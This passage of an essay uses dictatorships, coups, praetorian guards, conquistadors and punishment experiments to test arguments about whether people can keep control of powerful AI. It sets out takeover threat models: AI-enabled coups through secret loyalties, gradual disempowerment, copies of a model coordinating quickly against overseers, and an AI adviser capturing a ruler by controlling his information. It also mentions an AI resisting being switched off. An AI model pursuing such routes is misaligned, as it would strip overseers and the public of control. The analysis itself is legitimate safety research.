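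The way dictators fall fits the theory. According to *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*, elites in the army and government have removed most of them, and civilian protesters have removed far fewer. Mass uprisings occur in less than 4 per cent of years under autocratic rule, and nearly 60 per cent of autocratic regimes have never faced a major nonviolent campaign. A dictator seems to have more to fear from a few hundred people who work for him, especially soldiers, than from millions of other citizens.

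*Without Fundamental Advances, Rebellion and Coup d'État are the Inevitable Outcomes*, an unfinished forum post, instead uses dictatorships to question the argument that people will inevitably lose control of powerful AI systems. It repeats that argument with a dictator in place of the people and a large country in place of the AI system. On this reasoning, rebellion is inevitable because fear is an imprecise way to secure loyalty and the country keeps acquiring new abilities. There should then have been hardly any dictatorships in any period of history. There have been a great many, so the reasoning must be wrong somewhere, and perhaps it is wrong for AI too.

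Dictatorship is a good comparison for human control of AI, because a dictator is one man whose subjects could easily overpower him. He survives because they find it hard to act together. Each subject has to worry that if he rebels, the others will stay at home or inform on him, and some of them profit from the regime. People might likewise keep strong AI systems in check by preventing them from relying on one another. This would be harder with many copies of the same system, which might act as one.

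### How far an AI system resembles an autocrat

Selectorate theory also shows where the comparison between autocrats and AI systems fails. An autocrat's power comes almost entirely from other people's obedience. Today's AI systems also need people, who run the power stations and repair the data centres. But a system that could do this work with machines would need nobody's obedience. In the example, the coalition would shrink from 100 people to none, and the system would provide clean water only if that happened to be one of its goals.

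An autocrat also grows old and dies. His backers may desert him when he falls ill, because they can see that he will soon be unable to pay them. Mao's death allowed policies he would probably never have accepted. Software doesn't age, and someone can copy it before the hardware fails. Bad rule by an AI system could therefore last much longer than bad rule by a person, unless people could still replace the system.

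In other ways, an AI system might be less dangerous than an autocrat. It need not crave status, enjoy cruelty or want to pass power to its children. Ambitious people seek power, whereas developers choose which AI systems to build and could select against ambition. A system might also measure the harvest itself instead of relying on frightened officials. These differences would prevent many of the harms that autocrats cause, but not all. A system might still try to control people so that they could never turn it off, as Bengio fears. The Great Leap Forward also did not need cruelty to start, and an AI system that gave slightly too much weight to output might have had accurate harvest figures and still taken the grain.

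### Rulers who could replace their supporters

Bengio warned in an essay for the *Journal of Democracy* that a few people in control of superhuman AI systems would have more power than anyone in history. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later relied on. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into computer networks.

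Hadshar told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that anyone who wants to stage a coup, invade a country or run a company the size of Amazon currently needs thousands of people to cooperate, which limits how outrageous the project can be. Money can't easily remove this limit, because people have particular skills, refuse some kinds of work and are hard to coordinate in large numbers. A rich person with enough computing power could instead make more copies of an AI system. Hadshar does not think today's systems could bring this about. She said that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect concentrations of power within the range already seen in history.

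Hadshar takes seriously the objection that nearly everyone would lose, including most of today's elites, and so would join together to prevent it, but thinks they might fail. Events could move faster than courts and parliaments, and a war or mass unemployment might distract people. They might not be able to tell an ordinary corrupt deal from a permanent shift of power. Some elites might also become so rich from AI that they saw no reason to object. These are forecasts, and people have sometimes organised quickly against an obvious threat.

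Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without anybody plotting to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems gradually took over these roles, governments and companies would have less reason to consider what people wanted. Each replacement might make sense to whoever decided on it. Voters could still object, but Kulveit and his colleagues think formal rights would be harder to defend once the people who held them were no longer needed.

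Oil-rich states provide a partial test. A government funded by oil does not have to collect much tax, so it has less need to bargain with its citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods, in many cases from before they produced any oil, and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them more autocratic. Norway was a secure democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. Oil may therefore do more to keep existing autocrats in power than to bring down democracies.

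The comparison with oil states could mislead in either direction. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and workers, so a state that relied on AI for everything would be a more extreme case. But citizens of the Gulf monarchies have often been well off without having much political power, so losing influence need not mean becoming poor. Hadshar imagines something similar in the United States, where elections would continue and candidates would compete to offer the best handouts, while a small group with the best AI systems decided on foreign policy and investment and influenced what voters believed.

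### AI systems as "many hands"

One proposed remedy is to have AI systems refuse to take part. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the values the company wants them to have. It notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the help of many people, including soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and could fail if enough people refused. It raises the concern that AI systems could remove this check by doing the work instead. It therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power requires, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic.

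However, copies of one model don't provide the same protection as many people. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the plotters instead use 1,000 copies of one AI model that all behave alike, and the model has the same 1 per cent chance of refusing, the plot has a 99 per cent chance of going ahead. Real people don't decide independently, since fear and propaganda affect many of them at once. But even if they acted as only ten independent groups, each with a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the plot would have about a 10 per cent chance of failing.

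The copies could also be more reliable than people. If developers trained a model to refuse in 99 per cent of such cases, its refusals alone would stop most plots. The plotters would have to retrain it or use another model, which might be easy for a government or the company itself. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking models for secret loyalties and making sure that no small group has sole access to the most capable ones. Hadshar also wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have AI systems as good as the government's. She warns that a measure aimed at one kind of power grab could make it easier for someone else to seize power.

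A system that can refuse its own developer can also weaken legitimate control, because it has to judge which orders are legitimate and may judge wrongly. Anthropic limits this risk in its constitution by asking Claude to object openly and decline to help, without deceiving or sabotaging the people who legitimately oversee it. Those people could then still switch it off, as could plotters who had seized control of the off switch, but the plotters would still have to find someone or something else to do the work.

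## Armies and other servants stronger than their masters

Most governments keep an army that could overthrow them. In *The Civil-military Problematique*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (1996) asked how an army can be strong enough to do anything civilians ask of it, yet obedient enough to do only what they authorise. This is a principal-agent problem in which the agent is better armed than the principal. A landowner can take a dishonest steward to court, but a court has no force that could compel an army. If the harm from misalignment grows with relative power, civilians take a serious risk when they arm soldiers.

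### Guards who took power

The Praetorian Guard, a force of several thousand soldiers, protected the emperors of Rome. In AD 41, some of its officers murdered the emperor Caligula, and the guardsmen replaced him with his uncle Claudius while senators were still discussing whether to restore the republic. In 193 the guard killed Pertinax, who had tried to discipline it. According to the Roman historian Cassius Dio, the guardsmen then auctioned the empire from their camp, and Didius Julianus won by offering each of them 25,000 sesterces. He ruled for about nine weeks. Septimius Severus marched on Rome with legions from the Danube, dismissed the guardsmen and replaced them with his own men.

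The Praetorian Guard was much weaker than the legions. It could make and kill emperors because it was close to them and no other force in the city could match it, but it couldn't protect the man it had chosen once an army of legions arrived. Its power came mostly from its access to the emperors, which they had granted.

The mamluks of medieval Egypt took over more completely. *al-Mamluk Takeover*, an online essay that treats the case as a precedent for AI, describes how Muslim rulers had bought foreign boys since the ninth century and trained them for ten to fifteen years as elite soldiers. The boys converted to Islam, and the sultan eventually freed them and gave them land. Rulers hoped that soldiers without local families or tribes would be loyal to them alone. A mamluk's sons could not become mamluks, and his land returned to the state when he died, although some mamluks got around these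 rules.

Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who feared his own relatives, bought about a thousand of these boys and housed them on an island in the Nile. In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt, and the sultan died during the campaign. His widow and a court eunuch hid the death and ran the state with the mamluk commanders, whose troops defeated the invaders and captured Louis. The sultan's son Turanshah arrived to take the throne and threatened to purge the senior mamluks, who killed him on 2 May 1250. They made the widow head of state and later put a ten-year-old from the old dynasty on the throne while they kept the real power.

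The essay concludes that an agent's initial alignment does not guarantee that it will stay aligned. But it is unclear whether the mamluks' goals had changed, because men who wanted to keep their rank and land had good reason both to obey al-Salih and to kill his son. The old safeguards stopped a single mamluk from founding a dynasty, but did little to stop a thousand men who had grown up together from acting as one.

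The new rulers had the same problem as the dynasty they replaced. The mamluk regime lasted 267 years and had 47 sultans, who reigned for an average of 5.7 years. A new sultan usually replaced his predecessor's senior men with his own comrades. The mamluks were a disaster for the dynasty that had bought them, but Egypt did fairly well under their rule. The mamluks defeated the Mongols in 1260, and Cairo became one of the largest and richest cities in the medieval world. According to the political scientist Lisa Blaydes, the mamluks held most of Egypt's arable land collectively and granted it to individuals for limited periods. They therefore needed people to farm it, which gave them a reason not to ruin the country.

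### How rulers lose office

*The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (Blaydes and Chaney, 2013) compares how long monarchs ruled in western Europe and in the Islamic world. Their reigns were about equally long in the eighth century, but Christian kings later ruled longer than Muslim sultans. Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to how rulers raised armies. European kings relied on local lords who could bargain with them, whereas sultans imported slave soldiers and so had less need to compromise with powerful subjects. If this is right, avoiding dependence on near-equals made a ruler less safe.

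This agrees with the idea that rough equals restrain one another, but the two regions differed in many other ways. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found in *Delivering Stability* (2014) that European monarchs were safer where the eldest son inherited, presumably because everyone knew in advance whom to support. Sultans often had several sons with a plausible claim to the throne. Comparing whole regions can't easily separate the effect of slave soldiers from that of inheritance. It also measures how safe rulers were, which doesn't show whether they treated their subjects well.

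Milan Svolik, in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), counted 303 dictators who lost office unconstitutionally between 1945 and 2002. Coups removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent, popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Svolik counts any removal by government insiders as a coup, so soldiers did not carry out all of them. But soldiers also decide many uprisings by refusing to fire on the crowd, as the Egyptian army did in 2011 before taking power itself.

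Coups have become a less common way for autocrats to fall since the Cold War. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think a change in Western governments' foreign policy goals almost certainly contributed. Military regimes also became rarer, falling from 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to under 10 per cent by the time of the paper.

The most widely used list of coups comes from the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. Their 2011 version had 227 successful coups from 1950 to 2010. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 removals by coup in their data from 1950 to 2024. If the two counts are comparable, the rate fell from about 3.7 a year through 2010 to about 1.3 a year after that. The decline has not been steady. Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers seized power in Myanmar and in six African countries, two of which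 had two coups each. In 2025 they did so in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau.

The world has nearly 200 countries, so 1.3 successful coups a year means that more than 99 per cent of governments get through a typical year without one. That is a low rate if most armies could overthrow their governments. If every country ran the same risk, each would still have about a 28 per cent chance of a successful coup over fifty years. But coups are concentrated in poor countries and in those that have had one before, while some rich countries have had none in living memory.

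### Why armies in democracies obey

In 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea and had publicly opposed Truman's policy. MacArthur was a war hero and probably more popular than Truman at the time, but he went home. In Britain, soldiers last removed a government from office in the seventeenth century. Dozens of other democracies have also controlled their armies for generations, although no civilian force in those countries could have resisted them. These cases are the best evidence against Bengio's second premise.

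Armies in stable democracies may seem more reliably obedient than they are, since people call a democracy stable partly because its army hasn't overthrown it. Chile had a long record of elected government and a reputation for obedient soldiers until 1973, when its armed forces bombed the presidential palace and began nearly seventeen years of military rule. But obedient armies are too common for this labeling to explain them all.

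Divided command can't be the main reason that democratic armies obey, since dictators divide their armies at least as carefully as democracies do and still lose office to them. In the United States, no general controls all the services, and state governors normally command the National Guard. Many autocrats also divide their forces, often by creating a second army to watch the first. Such measures seem to help. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) reports that a 2012 study by Jonathan Powell found coups were both rarer and less likely to succeed where rulers had taken them. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) adds that creating a new armed force can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent, because officers see a rival being built.

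Armies also depend on civilians for money, food and fuel. A parliament's control of the budget is a weak restraint by itself, since soldiers who overthrow the government can take the treasury. It is harder for them to make civilians work for them. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The heads of the regular army would not fight them, and the government fled. But workers went on a general strike, officials ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days.

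Strikes don't always work. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, large numbers of doctors, teachers and civil servants walked out, but the generals stayed in power through years of civil war. The army owned large businesses, which made it less dependent on civilians than Kapp had been.

The need for many officers to act together seems more important. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most soldiers in a coup want above all to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win. This is why plotters hurry to the radio station and announce that they have already won. McMahon and Slantchev add that some plotters may back out, that everyone has to prepare in secret, and that the plotters must win over or neutralise units that know nothing of the plan. McMahon and Slantchev also suggest that size might help to explain why the Soviet, Chinese and North Korean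 armies stayed out of politics, though they think few countries have enough people for armies that large.

A coup can fail because too few soldiers follow it. In April 1961, four retired French generals and a force of elite paratroopers seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. De Gaulle, in uniform, gave a speech on television and radio forbidding soldiers to obey the generals. Conscripts heard it on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate with the revolt, and it collapsed within days.

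This makes the army a less clear counterexample. An army may be far stronger than the civilians it obeys, but each officer is much weaker than the rest of the army. The soldiers restrain one another, rather as Boehm's foragers restrained would-be chiefs. But their need to coordinate doesn't explain which side they will choose. If every soldier had expected the others to support the generals, the same fear of fighting comrades would have made the coup succeed.

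The remaining explanation for why armies obey civilians is what soldiers believe. Samuel Huntington argued in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) that civilians should let officers run military affairs, because a professional officer corps will then stay out of politics. The sociologist Morris Janowitz wanted soldiers to remain closer to the society they serve, but he also relied on professionalism. The idea is hard to test if being professional partly means staying out of politics. If it doesn't, some cases count against the idea, such as the highly trained Japanese officers who interfered in politics in the 1930s.

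Huntington's advice also fits the American record poorly. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver's later book *Armed Servants* tested it on the Cold War. Civilians constantly intruded on military matters and the officer corps became more politicised, yet civilian control survived. Feaver proposed that soldiers decide whether to "work" or "shirk", as other agents do. But the threat of punishment can't keep a whole army obedient, because somebody with weapons would have to do the punishing.

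In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) returned to his original article and judged it right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice. Thirty years of American experience had shown him the importance of norms, above all the norm that civilians have the right to be wrong. Norms seem to me the most convincing explanation, at least when combined with the need to coordinate. An ambitious general can't find partners if most officers think a coup would be wrong and know that the others think so too.

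MacArthur disagreed with Truman about how to fight a major war, but both accepted that the president had the right to decide. This suggests that a strong agent may be safe even if its goals are quite different from its principal's, as long as they agree on who has the last word. That agreement has to hold when the stakes are high, which it did not in Chile.

### The guardianship dilemma

Many scholars think that a ruler who strengthens an army against an enemy must accept a greater risk of a coup. McMahon and Slantchev disagree, arguing that a general who seizes power also inherits the enemy.

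In their model, a ruler gives a general an army of strength *s*, which combines his competence with the resources he gets. The ruler's own guards have strength 1. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, which succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1). Afterwards an outside threat of strength *T* arrives, and the army defeats it with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, and his place under the present ruler is worth *b*. Defeat is worth nothing, and a coup costs him *c* whether or not it works. His expected payoffs are therefore

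loyalty: *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*)

coup: [*s*/(*s* + 1)] × [*s*/(*s* + *T*)] − *c*.

McMahon and Slantchev use *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3 in their graphs. With those values and an army of strength 4, a general facing a threat of strength 1 gets 0.2 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup, so he rebels. If the threat also has strength 4, the throne is less worth having, and he gets 0.125 from loyalty and 0.1 from a coup, so he stays loyal.

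In this model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always avoid a coup by limiting the army. With these values, the largest army that stays loyal has a strength of about 1.2 if there is no threat, 2.2 if the threat is 1 and 4.5 if it is 4. The ruler risks either a coup or defeat when the general knows more about the enemy than she does. If she builds an army of strength 4 and the threat turns out to be 1, the general attempts a coup with an 80 per cent chance of success. If she builds an army of strength 2.2 and the threat turns out to be 4, he stays loyal but has only about a 35 per cent chance of defeating it. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats causes coups, rather than the threats themselves.

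As evidence, McMahon and Slantchev cite one study that found fewer coups during wars and another that found fewer during international crises, when rulers and generals should find it easier to agree about the danger. But officers at the front also have less opportunity to plot, and crises can make governments more popular. The findings fit the model but give little reason to prefer it to these explanations.

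The model refutes the claim that a stronger army is always more dangerous, but not Bengio's second premise, which compares agents of different strength in otherwise equal conditions. When the threat is 1, a general with an army of strength 2 stays loyal while one with an army of strength 4 rebels, although both want the same things. An army of strength 100 would stay loyal only if the threat were above about 147, and it would lose to such an enemy more often than not. Outside danger therefore does little to restrain an agent much stronger than everyone else.

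McMahon and Slantchev also assume that every general is a would-be ruler, meaning that *b* + *c* is less than 1. If *b* + *c* is 1 or more, the general stays loyal however strong he becomes. One could count shame, or respect for the constitution, as a large part of *c*. The generals of stable democracies would then fall under the case that McMahon and Slantchev exclude to keep the model interesting, and making them stronger would do no harm.

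In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler also does better to appoint the ablest general from a privileged group and give him fewer resources. Several scholars have argued instead that dictators prefer loyal but incompetent officers to competent ones. McMahon and Slantchev traced 27 members of Saddam Hussein's high command from the last two years of the Iran-Iraq War, when he might have been expected to fear successful commanders. In the first few years after the war, 11 kept their posts and 8 were promoted. Two had retired, two had died and the fate of four was unknown. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept about three-quarters of the survivors. This is a small sample from one country, and McMahon and Slantchev call the evidence only suggestive.

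Applied to AI, McMahon and Slantchev's advice would be to use a capable system but limit the power it is given. This works in their model because competence and resources are multiplied together, so a brilliant general without soldiers is harmless. An AI system that could persuade or pay people to help it would be harder to contain. The model also ends after one encounter with the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev note that an army built for a great threat could become very dangerous if the threat suddenly disappeared, and that a ruler might even prefer the hostilities to continue.

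### Conquest by small groups

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that an agent may not need to be stronger than everyone else to take over. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec Empire, with millions of subjects, had fallen. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took several of the most important Indian Ocean ports for Portugal within about a decade, with a few thousand men at most. Kokotajlo argues that a modest advantage in technology and experience can let a small group take over a much larger society, so AI systems might not need an enormous lead over humanity.

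Critics of the comparison reply that disease was a large part of why Cortés won. The people of the Aztec capital drove him out in June 1520 and killed many of his men. Smallpox then killed many people in the city, including the new emperor, before the Spaniards returned to besiege it. The Portuguese case helps test this reply because Afonso's opponents had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But his conquests were more limited than those of Cortés. He held ports and sea routes, left most of the interior alone, and failed to take Aden in 1513.

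Local allies may matter even more. Tens of thousands of people from Tlaxcala and other cities fought beside Cortés against the Aztecs, and Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war, so it is misleading to say that 500 men defeated an empire. But these alliances also make the precedent more worrying in one way, because many people who could have combined against the newcomers joined them instead. They already hated the Aztecs, whom they had fought for years, and knew very little about Spain.

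Cortés was also a disobedient agent. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had sent him to explore and trade, then tried to recall him, but Cortés sailed anyway. When Velázquez sent a larger force to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited most of the survivors. The Spanish crown had more success from much farther away. Pizarro's brother Gonzalo rebelled and took control of Peru in the 1540s, so the king sent Pedro de la Gasca, a priest with few troops but the authority to grant pardons. Gonzalo's men deserted him on the battlefield in 1548 because they wanted to keep their estates lawfully, which only the king could allow.

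### An adviser to an autocrat

A servant can also gain control by deciding what the master knows. In *Dictatorships Will Be Vulnerable to Algorithms*, a *WIRED* forecast for 2025, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an AI system could capture a dictatorship more easily than a democracy. It might only have to manipulate the dictator, one suspicious man, whereas to take power in the United States it would have to manipulate the president, Congress, the courts, state governments and the press.

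In *Nexus* (2024), Harari compares such a system with Sejanus, who commanded the Praetorian Guard under the emperor Tiberius. Tiberius moved to the island of Capri, and Sejanus controlled much of the information that reached him. Sejanus also used the emperor's fear of plots to get rid of rivals. For a few years he was perhaps the most powerful man in Rome, though the emperor could have had him killed at any time.

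In AD 31, Tiberius secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and sent the Senate a letter denouncing Sejanus, who was dead by the end of the day. Sejanus had not controlled every route by which information reached the emperor. The story supports Harari's claim that one man is easier to deceive than many institutions, but it also shows how a second source of information can save him. An autocrat could likewise consult AI systems from several developers, if he could find any he trusted.

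Democracies have more of these independent sources, but they could lose some of that advantage if ministers, judges and journalists all relied on the same AI model, because a single flaw or hidden loyalty in it could mislead them all. Harari's argument also has little bearing on a system that could take power by force, because such a system would not need to persuade anyone.

### Human servants and AI systems

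Dividing commands could work for AI systems if the systems differ enough from one another. Two generals have separate careers and often dislike each other, whereas two copies of a model may have the same goals. A developer would need to train the systems differently and stop those that guard one another from making a deal.

A coup usually requires many officers to act together, and this obstacle would probably be weaker for AI systems. A plotter can't be sure what his colleagues will do and may die if he guesses wrong. A copy of an AI model could often predict what other copies would do by considering what it would do itself, and it might not fear deletion as a soldier fears execution. If AI agents can act together without long preparation, their overseers would get much less warning than rulers get of human plots. Overseers would have some advantages over a ruler, however, because they can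 record the systems' messages and test thousands of copies in staged situations.

The threat of a general strike can restrain AI systems only while they need people to keep them running. A strike also requires people to notice that someone has seized power. Kapp's troops marched into Berlin in the open, but an AI system that gradually gained influence over a lawful government might never give people an obvious moment to stop working.

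In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the general's restraint depends on having the same enemy as the ruler. A general usually loses his position, and perhaps his life, if a foreign army wins. An AI system would share that danger only if the enemy's victory would frustrate the system's goals. If both sides in a war used copies of the same AI system, the outcome might make little difference to its goals.

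AI systems could also hold beliefs about who should rule. Developers could try to train an AI system to accept its legitimate overseers' decisions even when it thinks they are wrong, and if they succeeded, this would matter more than any of the other restraints. But soldiers don't learn this norm only from the army. They grow up among civilians, have friends and relatives who would suffer under military rule, and expect to return to civilian life. Armies also promote officers slowly, so by the time someone commands a large force, colleagues have usually watched him for twenty or thirty years.

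## Laboratory experiments on people with unequal power

In a laboratory, researchers can assign power at random and vary how much people get while keeping everything else the same. They can't do this with historical cases, so they can't observe what would have happened in Chile in 1973 if the army had been weaker, or how Mao would have treated people if he had never risen above a provincial office. Some laboratory experiments test whether people cooperate because others can punish them, which bears on Bengio's third premise. Others test whether holding power makes people behave worse.

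### Punishment among equals

Economists usually study punishment with the public goods game. *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2005; published in a journal in 2008) uses a version in which four people each get 20 units of play money per round, worth 4 pence a unit. Without talking, each person decides how much to put in a common pot. The experimenter then pays every member 0.4 units for each unit in the pot, so a contributed unit is worth 1.6 units to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it.

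If everybody contributes everything, each person ends the round with 32 units, and if nobody contributes, each ends with 20. But someone who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything ends with 44, and the others end with 24. Contributions in this game typically fall from round to round until hardly anyone contributes anything.

Punishment adds a second stage. After seeing what the others contributed, players can spend their own money to reduce someone else's income. If a player contributes *c*, the group contributes *C* in total, and each point of punishment costs its recipient *e*, then the player's income for the round is

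20 − *c* + 0.4 × *C* − (points given) − *e* × (points received).

Nikiforakis and Normann varied only *e*, the effectiveness of punishment. They had 30 groups of four people, with six groups at each level of *e*, and each group played ten rounds together. Players' ID numbers changed every round and nobody learned who had punished them, so players could not take revenge.

| Effectiveness *e* | Average contribution, all rounds (out of 20) | Average contribution, rounds 6–10 | Average income per round | Share contributing everything in rounds 9–10 |
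|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no punishment) | 4.7 | 1.9 | 22.8 | 2% |
| 1 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 22.3 | 15% |
| 2 | 11.8 | 11.4 | 23.9 | 35% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 26.2 | 52% |
| 4 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 28.1 | 75% |

Contributions rose over time when punishment effectiveness was 3 or 4, stayed roughly level when it was 2, and fell when it was 1 or when people couldn't punish. Only the groups at 3 and 4 ended up significantly better off than groups that couldn't punish.

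The payoffs help to explain this. Someone who keeps all 20 units gains 12, because contributing them would have returned only 8. At effectiveness 4, the other three can cancel that gain by spending one unit each. At effectiveness 1, they would have to spend four each, and everyone would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. People also needed to punish less when punishment was more effective. They bought 102 points in all at effectiveness 4, compared with 300 at effectiveness 1.

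How effective punishment must be to sustain cooperation is less clear-cut than the averages suggest. Nikiforakis and Normann report no significant difference between contributions at effectiveness 2 and 3, and contributions varied a great deal between groups with the same rules. At effectiveness 1, one group contributed 15.6 on average and another about 2.

Still, the players were equals at every level, so equality alone did not keep them cooperating. Players who can't punish are somewhat like Hume's creatures, who could never make us feel their resentment, and being equally powerless didn't help them. Bengio's third premise therefore needs qualifying, because similar ability restrains people only if the penalties they can impose outweigh what someone gains by letting the others down. Deterring an agent that stood to gain much more than 12 units would take a much harsher penalty.

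Weak punishment can reduce cooperation. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson found that when punishers publicly committed in advance to a penalty that was too weak, people cooperated less than they did without any punishment. One major reason was that punishers showed less trust once they had a penalty available. Punishment also costs both sides money, and Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that its overall effect on group earnings is less clear than its effect on cooperation. Group earnings tend to look better in longer games, because most of the fines come at the start and the benefits continue.

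A group of four is also very small compared with most societies. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, punishment loses much of its effect, though not all, if each person's return from a contribution shrinks as the group grows. Returns usually shrink in this way when a whole country or the whole world would benefit from restraining someone. Restraining someone was easier for Boehm's foragers, who could all see one another.

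### One strong player and three weak ones

*Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) reports an experiment with groups of four. In four versions, one member could punish more effectively than the other three, and the degree of inequality differed between versions. In two comparison versions, everyone had the same power to punish.

The effect of a strong player was hard to predict. He might get everyone to contribute by punishing alone, which would solve the problem of people leaving punishment to others. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had argued that a few very powerful actors can often establish a pattern of behaviour by themselves. But a strong player also has less to fear from the others, and if he contributes nothing, they may copy him.

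Suppose the strong player has effectiveness 5 and the three weak players have 1 each, for an average of 2. If a weak player keeps everything, the strong player can cancel the gain of 12 by spending 2.4 units. If the strong player keeps everything, the weak players must spend 4 units each to cancel the gain, twice what they would need if everyone had effectiveness 2.

In the experiment, unequal groups cooperated as much as equal groups with the same average effectiveness, and were just as efficient. Nikiforakis and colleagues also found that strong players contributed about as much as weak ones, but punished more and earned more. (An earlier draft by Nikiforakis and colleagues reported that strong players contributed less, so that finding may depend on the analysis or on which treatments they included.)

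This counts against a simple reading of Bengio's second premise, in which any increase in relative power should make a selfish player do more harm. It fits better with the threshold that Hobbes, Hume and Hart suggest, because the three weak players could still punish the strong one if they acted together. The strong players took a larger share, as the bargaining model predicts, but not by contributing less.

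A weak player who faces a strong one alone has nobody to join forces with. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) had 120 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Two players who cooperated got 1 unit each, two who defected got nothing, and someone who defected against a cooperator gained 3 while the cooperator lost 2. After each round, either player could give up 1 unit to punish the other, who then lost 4 units if the punisher was strong and 1 if the punisher was weak. Everyone played fifty rounds with a partner of the same strength and fifty with a partner of different strength.

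Strong players cooperated in 84 per cent of rounds with a strong partner and 78 per cent with a weak one. Weak players cooperated in 77 per cent of rounds with a strong partner and 70 per cent with a weak one. Both cooperated more with partners who could hurt them, as the second premise predicts, but the difference was small, and strong players still cooperated with weak ones in most rounds.

Punishment itself didn't seem to make people cooperate. Players who had defected switched to cooperation 48 per cent of the time if their partner had just cooperated, and 10 per cent if the partner had defected too. Being punished as well didn't make them more likely to switch. Between two strong players, punishment made defectors less likely to switch. Those whose partner had cooperated switched 71 per cent of the time if the partner didn't punish them, but only 22 per cent if the partner did. Some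 players took revenge on strong punishers, but nobody did so on a weak one. Bone and colleagues suggest that people may see punishment from a strong player as an attempt to get ahead, and so as illegitimate.

One possible explanation was that players had to cooperate fully or not at all, so punishment could not lead them to cooperate a little more. *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016) tested this by letting players choose how much to invest. Punishment from strong players still did not increase cooperation.

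Either player in the 2015 game could also sit out a round, which Bone and colleagues allowed so that a strong player couldn't force a weak one to keep cooperating while being cheated. Weak players sat out 19 per cent of rounds with strong partners and 12 per cent with weak ones. The option made the experiment a cleaner test of punishment, but it also made the results less informative about domination, since people facing a much more powerful party often can't leave.

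Bone and colleagues also describe a 2014 experiment by Nikiforakis, Jörg Oechssler and Anwar Shah, in which senior workers could suggest how much their juniors should invest and could punish those who refused. The juniors disobeyed when they could see that the senior was exploiting them, and obeyed more often when they did not know how much the senior earned. A strong party may therefore meet less resistance if it can hide what it gains.

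### Whether power changes the people who hold it

In the punishment experiments, a person may behave badly simply because nobody can stop them. Whether power also changes what people want is a separate question. If it does, the misalignment between a ruler and the public would grow with the ruler's power.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues made some participants leaders who decided how much money they and their followers would get. A leader could choose a payout that was good for the group, or one that reduced the group's total but increased the leader's own share. The researchers varied leaders' power by giving them either one follower or three, and by giving some of them more options for taking money at the group's expense. In the first study, with 478 participants, having more followers and having more options each independently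 made leaders more likely to enrich themselves this way.

The followers could not resist in any version of the game, so even a leader with one follower was completely dominant. Leaders with more power had more followers and could do a wider range of things to them. This extra power increased abuse, which doesn't fit the idea that harm depends only on whether the weak can fight back.

But power could produce this result without changing anybody's character. A leader with more ways of taking money is more likely to find one that seems worthwhile, and a leader with more followers may have more to take. The same person could behave well in one version of the game and badly in another without becoming any greedier. Bengio's second premise depends only on this simpler effect.

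A second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time and measured their personalities and hormones. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone. Leaders who scored well on honesty took less at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. This suggests that a short test of honesty may poorly predict how someone will behave after holding power for a while.

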